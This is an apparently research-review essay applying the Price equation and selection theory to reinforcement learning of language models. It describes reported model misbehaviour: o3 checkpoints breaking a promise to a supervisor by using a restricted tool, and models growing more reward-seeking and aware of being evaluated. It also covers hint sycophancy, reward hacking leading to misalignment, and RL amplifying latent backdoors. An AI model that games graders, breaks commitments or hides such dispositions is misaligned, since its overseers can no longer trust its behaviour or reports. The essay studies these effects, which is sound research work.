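The example of the model that gave step-by-step advice used two gradients to predict, before the update, how an unrewarded trait would change. Soubki and colleagues instead measure such changes after the update, by comparing the probabilities that the old and new policies give to the same completions. They use *trait hitchhiking* to mean that training, by shifting probability among completions, raises or lowers a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target. Formally, they average the selection term over the updates in a run and call an unrewarded trait a hitchhiker if this average isn't zero.

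The definition is broad because it applies whether or not the trait helps earn reward, and it sets no threshold to rule out chance changes. Drift also shifts the probability of traits, so nearly every unrewarded trait in a finite run would qualify to some small degree.

### Estimating selection between two checkpoints

The selection term, Cov(ω, s), is an average over every possible completion, so researchers can only estimate it from a sample for a language model. Soubki and colleagues save the model's weights before and after an update, then draw completions from the old policy on prompts not used in training. They score each completion for the trait and compute its probability under both sets of weights. The ratio of the two probabilities is ω, and the sample covariance of ω and s is the estimate.

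As a check, they draw two more samples, one from each policy, and take the difference between their mean trait scores. For a trait with a fixed score, this difference must match the estimate apart from sampling error, because the Price equation is an identity. Close agreement shows that the program computed the probabilities correctly and drew enough completions, but it doesn't confirm a theory of how training works. The estimate needs the updated policy, so it isn't a forecast, as Soubki and colleagues point out. It also doesn't use rewards, so the agreement would be just as close in a run with random rewards.

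The estimate is still useful because it is less noisy than the direct comparison when updates are small. Suppose half of a policy's completions have a yes-or-no trait. With 512 completions from each policy, the direct comparison has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. If the reweighting ratios vary as much as they typically did late in the third experiment below, the covariance from 512 completions has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Large updates remove this advantage because a few completions with very high ratios dominate the average.

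### A policy written as a table

The first experiment uses the toy policy with one logit per answer. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer has a hidden quality z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its chance of earning a reward rises with z. A second random number, ξ, helps determine whether the answer has the trait:

m = μ + γz + √(1 − γ²) ξ

An answer has the trait if m is above zero. The reward depends only on z. The parameter γ sets the correlation between m and quality, and μ sets how many answers have the trait. All answers start equally likely, so μ also sets the initial trait level. Training lasts 2,000 updates, each on 64 prompts with groups of eight answers, so each prompt comes up about 250 times.

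The trait rose when γ was positive and fell when γ was negative, while reward followed the same course in every setting. The trait's starting frequency limits how far it can move, and a trait that no answer has can't change at all. If training ended with the policy always choosing the best of the 16 answers, a trait that started at 50% would end at about 83% with γ = 0.5 and about 17% with γ = −0.5. A trait that started at 10% would end at about 33% with γ = 0.5.

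With only 8,192 answers, a program can calculate the selection term exactly, so the trait curve reconstructed from it had to match the real one. Estimating the term from samples was a more informative test. The estimated change over the whole run was within 0.0052 of the true change with 64 or more samples per update, but the error reached 0.0244 with fewer.

### Agreement with wrong hints

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint, for example that the user's guess was B. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, whatever the hint. Soubki and colleagues varied how often the hints were correct, from 10% to 90%. They ran three seeds per condition, with the same questions in every condition. Each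 run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

Soubki and colleagues measured the influence of wrong hints by writing two versions of each of 512 test questions, each with a different wrong hint. They counted how often the model chose the first version's hinted option when given that version, then subtracted how often it chose the same option when given the second. Counting only how often the model agreed with wrong hints would overstate their influence, because a weak model might pick the hinted option through a calculation error or a habit of choosing B.

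Suppose the correct answer is C, and the hint is B in the first version and D in the second. If the model answers B 40% of the time in the first version and 10% in the second, the hint's influence is 0.30. The average over all questions is zero for a model that ignores hints, even if it guesses or always answers B, and one for a model that always copies the hint.

| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint | Covariance of agreement with reward for a guessing model |
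|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 | −0.038 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 | +0.063 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 | +0.125 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 | +0.163 |
| No hints | 0 of 3 | – |

The influence of wrong hints stayed near zero when hints were correct 10% or 25% of the time, and in the control condition. The control models also learned the arithmetic, answering 99% of the test questions correctly when given no hint.

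To estimate the change, Soubki and colleagues calculated the covariance for each version of the questions, subtracted one from the other and summed the differences over all 100 updates. Averaged over seeds, the final estimate was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition, even where the model went from mostly ignoring hints to almost always copying them.

### Is following hints a hitchhiker?

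The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. Let q be the model's success rate, and suppose its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If the hint is right, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing, so their covariance within the prompt is q(1 − q). If the hint is wrong, agreeing never earns a reward, and the covariance is −q(1 − q)/3. When a share h of the hints are right, the average is

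q(1 − q)(4h − 1)/3

This covariance is zero when 25% of the hints are right, which is the success rate of random guessing, and positive when more are right. Copying took over only in conditions where the covariance was positive. For a model that can't yet do the arithmetic, following hints that are right 75% of the time triples the success rate, so following hints belongs with the traits that help earn reward.

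The factor q(1 − q) may explain why seeds in the same condition ended differently. If a model learns the arithmetic first, its success rate approaches 100%, which leaves little selection for copying. If it learns to copy first, all eight responses to a question agree, so the groups provide no training signal and the model may never learn the arithmetic. With hints that are right half the time, it would then earn about half the available reward, although arithmetic would earn nearly all of it. Soubki and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

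Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, separates two ideas that the word "hitchhiking" can confuse. There is *selection for* a trait if having it causes success, and *selection of* a trait if individuals that have it merely do better on average. In his example, a toy sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles happen to be red, only red marbles get through, but the toy selects for roundness. The trait in the table experiment is like redness, because reward depends only on the hidden quality. Following hints that are usually right is more like roundness. The definition of trait hitchhiking covers both, although "hitchhiking" suggests a trait that contributes nothing.

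The test questions complicate this, because all their hints were wrong. Agreeing with a wrong hint never earned a reward in training either, so it must have become more common because updates on questions with correct hints changed shared weights. Following wrong hints therefore did hitchhike, in the ordinary sense of the word, on the useful trait of following hints in general.

This also limits what can be forecast before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that under weak optimization, agreement with users' false beliefs rises if it covaries positively with reward among the starting model's completions. When each completion either agrees with the user or corrects them, this means that agreeing earns more on average than correcting. On questions with wrong hints, agreeing earns nothing, so the theorem implies agreement should fall. Yet five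 of the 15 runs with hints ended in almost complete agreement. The theorem assumes that training can adjust the answers to each prompt separately, which rules out effects that carry over from other prompts.

Shapira and colleagues also argue that if a checker is meant to test correctness but its rewards favour agreement, developers have misspecified the reward. In the hint experiment, the checker tested correctness as intended. The shortcut came from the training questions, whose hints were right more often than chance.

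### The widowbird's tail

Soubki and colleagues use the long-tailed widowbird to introduce hitchhiking, but an experiment that shortened and lengthened males' tails suggests that the tail itself contributes to fitness. According to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, the experiment used nine sets of four matched males. In each set, one male had his tail cut short, and a second had the removed feathers glued on, which lengthened his tail by about ten inches. A third had his tail cut and glued back at its normal length, to check whether cutting and gluing alone had an effect. The fourth received only a leg band.

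The groups had similar numbers of nests in their territories before the operation. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest. Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, also found that the shortened males held their territories as long as the others, which counts against the idea that long tails help males compete with one another. Since the males received their tails at random, there was, in Sober's terms, selection for long tails.

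The experiment didn't measure surviving descendants, so Soubki and colleagues could still be right that an artificial tail doesn't lead to more of them. In *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, an interview with Sridhar (2017), Andersson lists among the study's limits that it didn't test paternity or show why females prefer long tails. Females may prefer long tails because they indicate good genes, but the tail would still win mates directly, much as copying a reliable hint earns reward directly.

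### Features inside the network

The third experiment tracked traits inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with 2 billion parameters, during 20 updates on GSM8K. The traits came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that translated the model's activations into 32,768 features, at most 100 of which were active at each token. A completion's score for a trait was the highest activation that the corresponding feature reached in the completion.

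Soubki and colleagues chose the features before training. They sampled eight completions for each of 300 questions and, on half of the questions, calculated each feature's correlation with correctness. Among features active in at least 10% of the completions, they chose the five with the highest correlations (0.25 to 0.27), the five with the lowest (−0.37 to −0.40) and, as controls, five with correlations near zero. They confirmed the signs of the high and low correlations on the other half of the questions. They did not work out what any of the 15 features represented.

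The autoencoder read layer 12 of the network's 24 layers, which are numbered 0 to 23. Training changed only layers 13 to 23, which kept the transmission term at zero. At every update, 512 completions went into the estimate and another 1,024 into the direct comparison.

For the ten features that correlated with reward, the estimated and observed changes per update had a correlation of 0.98. The slope was 1.02, where 1 means that the estimates had the right size on average. The three runs had slopes from 0.94 to 1.08. Without the first three updates, when the features changed most, the correlation was 0.97 and the slope was 1.11. All the features at a given update shared the same 512 ratios, so the 200 points in each run amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests.

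The direction of the features' movement is more informative, because it could have turned out differently. Features that correlated positively with reward before training generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. The controls mostly stayed near their initial levels, with some temporary changes. The initial correlation therefore roughly predicted the direction of change, but not its size or timing.

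That success is a little surprising because the correlations pooled completions to different questions, and differences between questions contribute nothing to selection. A feature that is active on hard questions would correlate negatively with correctness even if it made no difference to the answer on any given question. Lin and colleagues compared completions to the same prompt and found that the covariance of length with reward had the wrong sign in two of three tasks. Ten features in one model aren't enough to show how often the initial correlation gives the right direction.

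The features also stopped moving early, around updates 3 to 5, while the share of correct training answers kept rising. That share averaged 16% over the first three batches and 63% over the last three. The model may have learned two things at different speeds. It is a base model, trained only to continue text, and each prompt showed it four solved questions before the real one, so it may invent another question after answering. Because the checker grades only the last answer, learning to stop in time would raise reward quickly and remove whatever features were active in the extra text. Soubki and colleagues don't examine the cause, but knowing what the features represent would help identify it.

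### When the measured layers change too

In a follow-up, Soubki and colleagues repeated the training with all 24 layers free to change. The same text could now produce different scores after an update, so they estimated both terms of the Price equation. They compared weights mostly three updates apart. The sum of the two terms had a correlation of 0.999 with the observed change, or 0.90 without the first interval, when the features changed most.

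The transmission term's average size was 55% of the observed change for the five features that initially correlated positively with reward, but only 2% for the five that correlated negatively. Feature 27505, one of the positively correlated five, became less active over the first three updates in all three runs. Selection favoured completions in which it was active, raising its level by about 0.10, but changes in the network lowered its scores on the same text by about 0.15.

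Over the first three updates, the ratios varied so much that the 512 completions behind these estimates were equivalent to only about 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Soubki and colleagues therefore measured the two terms again without ratios. They drew new completions from the updated model and scored them with both the old and the new network. The difference between the two scores gives the transmission term. Comparing the old network's scores on completions from the new and old models gives the selection term.

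The new measurements confirmed the opposite signs for feature 27505 in every run. For one of the controls, though, selection in the first run measured −0.14, while the original estimate was −0.05, and in the third run the two differed in sign. An auditor comparing widely separated checkpoints would do better to sample from both models than to rely on the ratios.

### The foxes and their critics

Belyaev started the fox experiment, Soubki and colleagues' second biological example, with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation became parents.

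*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) disputes that selection for tameness produced the foxes' spotted coats and floppy ears. The foxes descended from animals that Canadian farmers had bred for fur since the late nineteenth century. Some of those farmers selected for white spots, and their foxes occasionally had floppy ears too. Spots were more common in Belyaev's tame line (12%) than in the unselected line (1%), but ears that stayed floppy beyond three weeks of age were very rare in both (0.23% and 0.17%).

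Even the difference in spotting might be due to drift, since both lines descended from few animals. Kistner and colleagues note that the breeders periodically brought in foxes from other farms to limit drift, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Their skull measurements support the wider criticism. The skulls of tame and unselected foxes differed only slightly from each other, and both differed two to three times as much from those of wild foxes.

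*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a 2020 reply by Wright and colleagues, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that Lord and colleagues set too strict a standard for what counts as a trait of domestication. *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, by Lord, Larson and Karlsson, answers that researchers have rarely established how much two populations would differ without domestication.

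Lord and colleagues' standard includes testing whether tamer foxes within the selected line are more likely to have the trait. They found no data on this for any of the traits. Researchers can make the same comparison among a language model's completions to one prompt. They can also repeat the whole experiment to test for drift, which isn't possible with a single line of tame foxes. In the follow-up with all layers free to change, selection over the first three updates had the same sign in all three runs for each of the ten features that correlated with reward. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce this agreement.

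## Traits that spread across many training tasks

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on one kind of problem, such as grade-school mathematics. Companies train their models on many kinds at once, and a trait may raise reward on some, lower it on others and have no effect on the rest. The selection term for the whole run averages over all the prompts, so a trait that helps a little on every kind of problem can be selected more strongly than one that helps a lot on a single kind.

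Suppose training covers 50 tasks, and half of the answers to one task use a trick that raises the success rate on that task by 40 percentage points. The trick's covariance with reward is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 on that task, but only 0.002 averaged over all 50. A habit that appears in half of the answers to every task, and raises the success rate on each by 10 points, has an average covariance of 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025.

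Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with six colleagues from Apollo Research, Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Price estimate of Soubki and colleagues gives the total effect of reweighting between two checkpoints but doesn't separate it by cause. TSD is meant to identify which training pressures drive the change, so that developers can act on the cause of an unwanted trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. Van der Weij and colleagues checked TSD on several models and training pipelines.

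The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many *environments* (tasks with their own graders). Reasoning about what the grader will reward is one such strategy.

### A general strategy against local skills

*Physics of RL* proposes a mechanism for the same prediction. It calls a model *reward-seeking* if it habitually reasons about wanting reward and then acts accordingly. The paper's toy model divides answers into reward-seeking ones and others, and tracks three quantities in each environment: the share of answers that are reward-seeking, their success rate, and the success rate of the other answers, which depends on a "local skill".

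Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it succeeds more often than the other route. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and some of what the model learns in one environment carries over to others. Since both routes can eventually reach a perfect score, an early lead can decide the outcome because the other route then gets little practice.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete the local skill in two ways. It may succeed more often from the start, as long as the local skill doesn't improve too fast, or it may start with the same success rate and improve so much faster that it soon dominates.

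The effect of variety is easiest to see in a smaller version with an exact solution. Suppose reasoning about the grader succeeds 60% of the time on every task and never gets better. Solving a task directly succeeds 20% of the time at first and improves with practice. The model starts out reasoning about the grader in 1% of its answers. All tasks share this habit, so an update on any of them strengthens it everywhere, but direct skill stays on its own task. With N tasks, each gets 1/N of a fixed amount of training. Let p be the share of reward-seeking answers, g their success rate and q the success rate of direct solving:

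d/dt log(p/(1 − p)) = g − q

d/dt log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − p)/N

The first line is the replicator equation for two strategies. In the second, direct skill grows with practice, and the N tasks have to share the practice. Dividing one line by the other and integrating gives

log(p/p₀) = N [g log(q/q₀) + (1 − g) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

where p₀ and q₀ are the starting values. The bracket is largest when direct solving has caught up with reward-seeking, at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.382. If p reaches 100% before that point, the model stops practising direct solutions and reward-seeking wins for good. This happens when N exceeds log(1/p₀)/0.382, which is about 12 for a starting share of 1%.

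| Number of tasks | Highest share of reward-seeking answers | Strategy at the end | Direct success rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | Direct | 100% |
| 5 | 7% | Direct | 100% |
| 10 | 46% | Direct | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | Reward-seeking | 33% |
| 50 | 100% | Reward-seeking | 24% |

With 10 tasks, reward-seeking rises to nearly half of all answers and then disappears, so someone who checked the model midway would draw the wrong conclusion about where training was heading. With 20, the model settles on reward-seeking, which succeeds 60% of the time, although direct solving would have reached 100%. This loss occurs because the setup fixes reward-seeking's success rate at 60%. *Physics of RL* lets both strategies reach a perfect score, so you couldn't tell from reward alone which one the model had adopted.

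This result depends heavily on direct skills not carrying over between tasks. If 5% of the direct skill learned on one task carries over to each of the others, reward-seeking needs 29 tasks to win instead of 13. If 10% carries over, reward-seeking never wins, however many tasks there are, because direct skill always improves fast enough to catch up. One reader of *Physics of RL* made the related point that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably carries over well between environments too. Varied training therefore favours traits that generalize, which may include useful skills.

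A rarer strategy needs a greater variety of tasks to spread. Lowering the starting share from 1% to 0.1% raises the threshold in the example from 13 tasks to 19. With the ordinary gradient, rarity increases the number of tasks needed much more, because the gradient moves a rare strategy's logit only slightly. If both lines of the example use the ordinary gradient, reward-seeking needs about 55 tasks to reach half of all answers from a start of 1%, and about 540 from a start of 0.1%. In *Physics of RL*, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

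The post also reports simulations in which environments differ. Each environment has a random position in a space with 4 or 100 dimensions, and more learning carries over between environments that are closer together. Starting skills and learning speeds also vary. Reward-seeking still increased with the number of environments, as long as it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills. The simulations assume these two conditions and can't show whether they hold for language models.

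### Doubts about the toy model

*Physics of RL* lists several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, including that every answer is either reward-seeking or not, and that practice at one kind of answer does not improve the other. In practice, a model usually still has to write the code or solve the equation after identifying what the grader checks. The post suggests a variant in which local skill also improves reward-seeking answers, but not the reverse, which would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

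A commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. Learning a skill uses some of the network's capacity or training, which the toy model leaves out. If reward-seeking mostly relies on local skill, improving that skill further may be better than also learning to reason about the grader. But if one general skill could replace hundreds of local ones, the saving would favour it even from a low starting share. The prediction about variety therefore depends on how much capacity or training the network saves by reasoning about the grader, a quantity missing from the model.

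The model also doesn't predict whether reward-seeking causes harm. A reward-seeker might behave well because it tries to do what a good grader would reward, or it might behave badly once it concludes that nobody is grading.

To test this, *Physics of RL* proposes fine-tuning language models until reward-seeking is common enough to study and helps by a known amount. Researchers would first train the models on single environments to see whether a larger advantage makes reward-seeking take over faster, and to measure how much reward-seeking carries over to the environments left out. They would then train on larger sets to see whether reward-seeking could win from a lower starting share. According to the post, existing training runs are a poor test because researchers could not examine the assumptions one at a time.

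### Reward-seeking in o3

Researchers can use existing training runs to check whether reward-seeking grows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a run that trained its capabilities without safety training. The paper defines reward-seeking as how far a model's actions depend on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

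Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as fact. Counting written remarks about graders would be simpler, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down. If the prompt stated the grader's preference, a capable model might recognise a test and do whatever it expects the evaluator to want.

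They trained two copies of each checkpoint. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and users who prefer ordinary for-loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Their measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties. It is also zero for a model that writes more comprehensions only because the documents mention them, since both copies read about them.

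The grader gap, averaged over three features of coding style and 14 coding evaluations, rose from the early to the late checkpoints, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Højmark and colleagues also set other parties against each other, including users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and those gaps stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints absorb any instruction from the documents more readily.

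They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one evaluation, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, with about 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
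|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint also broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents about task completion barely changed its behaviour. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, possibly because all the documents discuss honesty. Only the set in which the grader rewards honesty did this for the late checkpoint. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model is honest.

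*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by Højmark and colleagues, describes tests of the measure on models with a known disposition. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gap always favoured the party that the version had learned to please. A version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, consistent with Redwood's view of how deeply each model had learned to cheat.

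Reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking. A model that always skips difficult tests in its code may do so out of narrow habit, without reasoning about the grader. And a reward-seeking model may never cheat if it expects the grader to detect cheating.

The o3 results are good evidence that reward-seeking rose during one run, at least in the situations tested. Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader spreads because it scores well in many environments, much as *Physics of RL* supposes. The results are weaker evidence for this prediction about task variety, because the checkpoints differ in how long they had been trained and the study doesn't compare them with a run of the same length on fewer kinds of task.

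The measure also doesn't show how general the disposition is. In a discussion of the post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one commenter doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could. The commenter thinks o3 tries to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, and that this probably doesn't extend far beyond them. They still expect that reinforcement learning could make sufficiently capable models partial fitness-seekers, with some of the same dangers. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, not as something a model either has or lacks.

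### No such effect in Olmo 3

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open language model, and found no effect. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that uses automatic checkers.) The project was part of a training course. Olmo 3 suits the question because its developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, along with thorough documentation.

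Besides using different models, the two studies sampled training differently. Højmark and colleagues followed several checkpoints through a run at a leading company, whereas vigji compared published checkpoints from before and after Olmo's reinforcement learning. Before that stage, Olmo also went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. According to *OlmoRL / GRPO*, a summary of the training system, the final reinforcement learning stage used a modified GRPO and about 100,000 prompts from four domains.

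The toy model allows for both results. Reward-seeking may have started out rarer in Olmo, four domains may provide too little variety, or Olmo may be too weak to gain much by reasoning about its grader. *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking raises reward only for "a sufficiently intelligent model" whose reward can be inferred. Because the toy model can explain either result after the fact, neither study tests it severely. A convincing test would vary the number of domains while keeping the model, the starting point and the amount of training the same.

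Reinforcement learning did change a related trait in Olmo. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model's outputs mention that someone may be testing it. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raised it substantially, DPO sharply lowered it, and reinforcement learning raised it again. Two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model differ only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and its outputs mentioned being tested roughly twice as often.

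Stating that a test may be under way differs from siding with the grader, so this doesn't contradict the replication attempt. But it makes it less likely that Olmo's reinforcement learning was too short to change any trait outside its reward. The collapse after DPO also shows that an earlier stage can leave a trait rare before reinforcement learning begins.

Training tasks with loopholes have had stronger effects on an Olmo model. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* let models learn to exploit their rewards, then tested them for harmful behaviour more generally. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, first fine-tuned on synthetic documents, became one of the most misaligned. Differences between training tasks could therefore matter as much as differences between models. If Olmo 3's checkers left few loopholes, attention to the grader would have added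 little to the reward it could get from honest work.

### Formats and rare behaviours

The format of an answer is another trait that many tasks share. In 2025 experiments, researchers trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of open datasets, so they knew which kinds of answer each model had seen. They then trained the models on mathematics with PPO, GRPO or Expert Iteration, which repeatedly samples answers and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. All three methods pushed a model towards one dominant kind of output, amplifying a pattern from its pretraining data.

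Models of different sizes trained on the same mixture settled on different output formats. Drift alone wouldn't produce a consistent dependence on size, so the dominant format probably depends partly on what a model of that size can do well. A format can therefore spread because it helps earn reward, not just because successful answers happen to use it. Writing code seems to have helped Qwen in this way.

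A model need not converge on one format. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also *route* problems, sending different ones to different strategies from the pretraining data. A model that routes well can keep many local strategies, which weakens the case for a single general one. The paper also found that training sometimes improves performance mainly by selecting among existing strategies, and only secondarily by improving them. In the toy model, this corresponds to a run in which shares change quickly and skills change slowly. A general strategy with an initial advantage does best under that condition.

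Selection can also make a trait common even if it was almost absent in earlier tests. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised a hidden behaviour from 0–0.2% of cases to 40–98% on inputs like those in training. On held-out tests, the behaviour appeared in 13–30% of cases.

### Spreading traits that developers want

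The same tendency to spread can be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, in realistic situations. The model's behaviour also improved outside the training domains, and the gains persisted when people tried to make it behave badly. It did better than a baseline that used the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 evaluations.

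Training only on health conversations gives the clearest case of a correlated response. The model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking that had nothing to do with health. The reward selected directly for the beneficial traits within the health conversations, but changes on tests so unlike the training prompts must have come through shared weights, as the step-by-step advice did in the example with one adjustable weight.

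In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the study with GRPO and open models, since OpenAI had not released its training data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 completions per prompt, or 51,200 completions in all. The main results held up: the traits improved in domains left out of training, scores on alignment benchmarks rose, and the model became more resistant to prompts asking it to play a harmful character.

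Two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic training data may not have been good enough for these newer models, and that the models had less room to improve. Selection theory predicts smaller gains when there is less room to improve, because a trait that nearly every answer already shows has little variance left to select on.

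Reward-seeking could also explain the correlated gains. A model that has learned to do what graders reward would become more truthful when graders reward truthfulness, and would score well on most alignment benchmarks. Højmark and colleagues warn that ordinary evaluations can't distinguish such a model from one that has acquired the intended disposition. Their method could do so by fine-tuning two copies of the beneficially trained model on documents that make opposite claims about whether graders reward honesty. If the gains reflect honesty itself, both copies should remain about equally honest.

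## What selection equations can forecast and where the analogy breaks

The forecast that varied training favours reward-seeking came from a toy model with its own rules for how skills grow. The Price equation could not have produced that forecast. It holds for any change to a policy, so no training run could contradict it, and it gives no way to calculate the covariance at the next step.

### The same covariance, two outcomes

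Suppose two policies each follow a fixed template in half of their answers. A grader that gives partial credit awards every template answer 0.6. The first policy's other answers all earn 0.4. The second policy's other answers also average 0.4, but 40% of them earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Each update multiplies an answer's probability by 1 + R − R̄, where R is the answer's reward and R̄ is the policy's mean reward. This is the small-step formula with raw rewards and a learning rate of 1.

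| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Template answers at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Covariance of template and reward | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| Template answers after one update | 55% | 55% |
| Covariance after one update | +0.050 | −0.017 |
| Template answers after two updates | 60% | 53% |

The two policies had the same initial covariance, but if training continues, the first ends up always using the template and the second never using it. The first update made the second policy's excellent answers 1.5 times as likely and its worthless ones half as likely, so its answers without the template now average 0.67.

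Under the replicator equation with raw rewards, the covariance itself changes at the rate

E[(R − R̄)²(s − s̄)]

where s is the trait score and s̄ its average. This is zero for the first policy and −0.06 for the second. Its own rate of change depends on a fourth-order average, that one on a fifth, and so on. This is the *closure problem*: a forecast needs an extra assumption that ends the chain. Soubki and colleagues say that their estimates need such a closure before they could forecast a training run.

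Some cases are easy to forecast. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* notes that in a population with only two types, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the equation can be run forward indefinitely. For a continuous trait, biologists often assume a normal distribution instead. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) gives conditions under which a modeller can merge types into groups without losing accuracy, such as equal fitness within each group. Only the first of the two policies meets that condition. Rad and colleagues could solve GRPO exactly for a prompt with one right and one wrong way to answer, but a language model's completions rarely fall into so few uniform groups.

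### The dispute in biology

According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the Price equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from properties of the population. The covariance of +0.05 has the same defect, since it combines what the grader rewards with which answers the policy produces.

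The economist Matthijs van Veelen takes this point furthest, arguing in *The problem with the Price equation* (2020) that the equation's generality leaves its terms without meaning. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated population whose fitness depends only on the square of a gene score. The usual straight-line version of the equation balances exactly, even though it gives a linear effect of 0.984 when the true one is zero. Many other versions balance equally well, so balancing can't be the reason to prefer one.

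van Veelen proposes checking whether the coefficients stay constant as the population changes. Applied to the eight answers, this test would expose a missing trait. With raw rewards and small steps, the slope of fitness on correctness equals the learning rate throughout training. If an analyst leaves correctness out, the slope on restating the question starts at 0.4 times the learning rate and climbs towards the full rate. The drifting slope is a sign that restating stands in for something else. Biologists often call such drift dynamic insufficiency, but van Veelen reserves that term for models that really lack the information to produce the next generation.

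In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner accepts that the Price equation predicts nothing by itself. Critics had compared it to a footballer's plan to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information. In *The mirror of physics*, Luque and Baravalle (2021) go further and treat the equation as a possible core for a unified evolutionary biology.

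For GRPO, Gardner's defence holds up reasonably well. The equation specifies what to measure and can be used to refute an explanation. If a trait rose while its selection term was zero, reweighting did not cause the rise. But a change can be divided between selection and transmission in more than one way. Suppose an internal feature has activation 2 on half of a policy's completions and 0 on the rest. An update makes the active completions 60% of the total and lowers their activation to 1.5, so the mean activation falls from 1 to 0.9. If selection is calculated with the old activations and transmission with the new frequencies, they contribute +0.20 and −0.30. With the new activations and the old frequencies, they contribute +0.15 and −0.25.

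Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that dividing a change into separate terms is pure algebra. The terms have a causal meaning only when someone specifies what to hold fixed. Economists face the same choice when they divide a wage gap into differences in education and differences in what education pays. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, likewise require an explicit causal model before reading the terms as causes. Frank sees no way to resolve the disagreement between people who find it misleading to isolate one force from a system and people who find it useful. Researchers who train language models have less need to resolve it, because they can change a single factor and repeat the run.

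### How training differs from evolution

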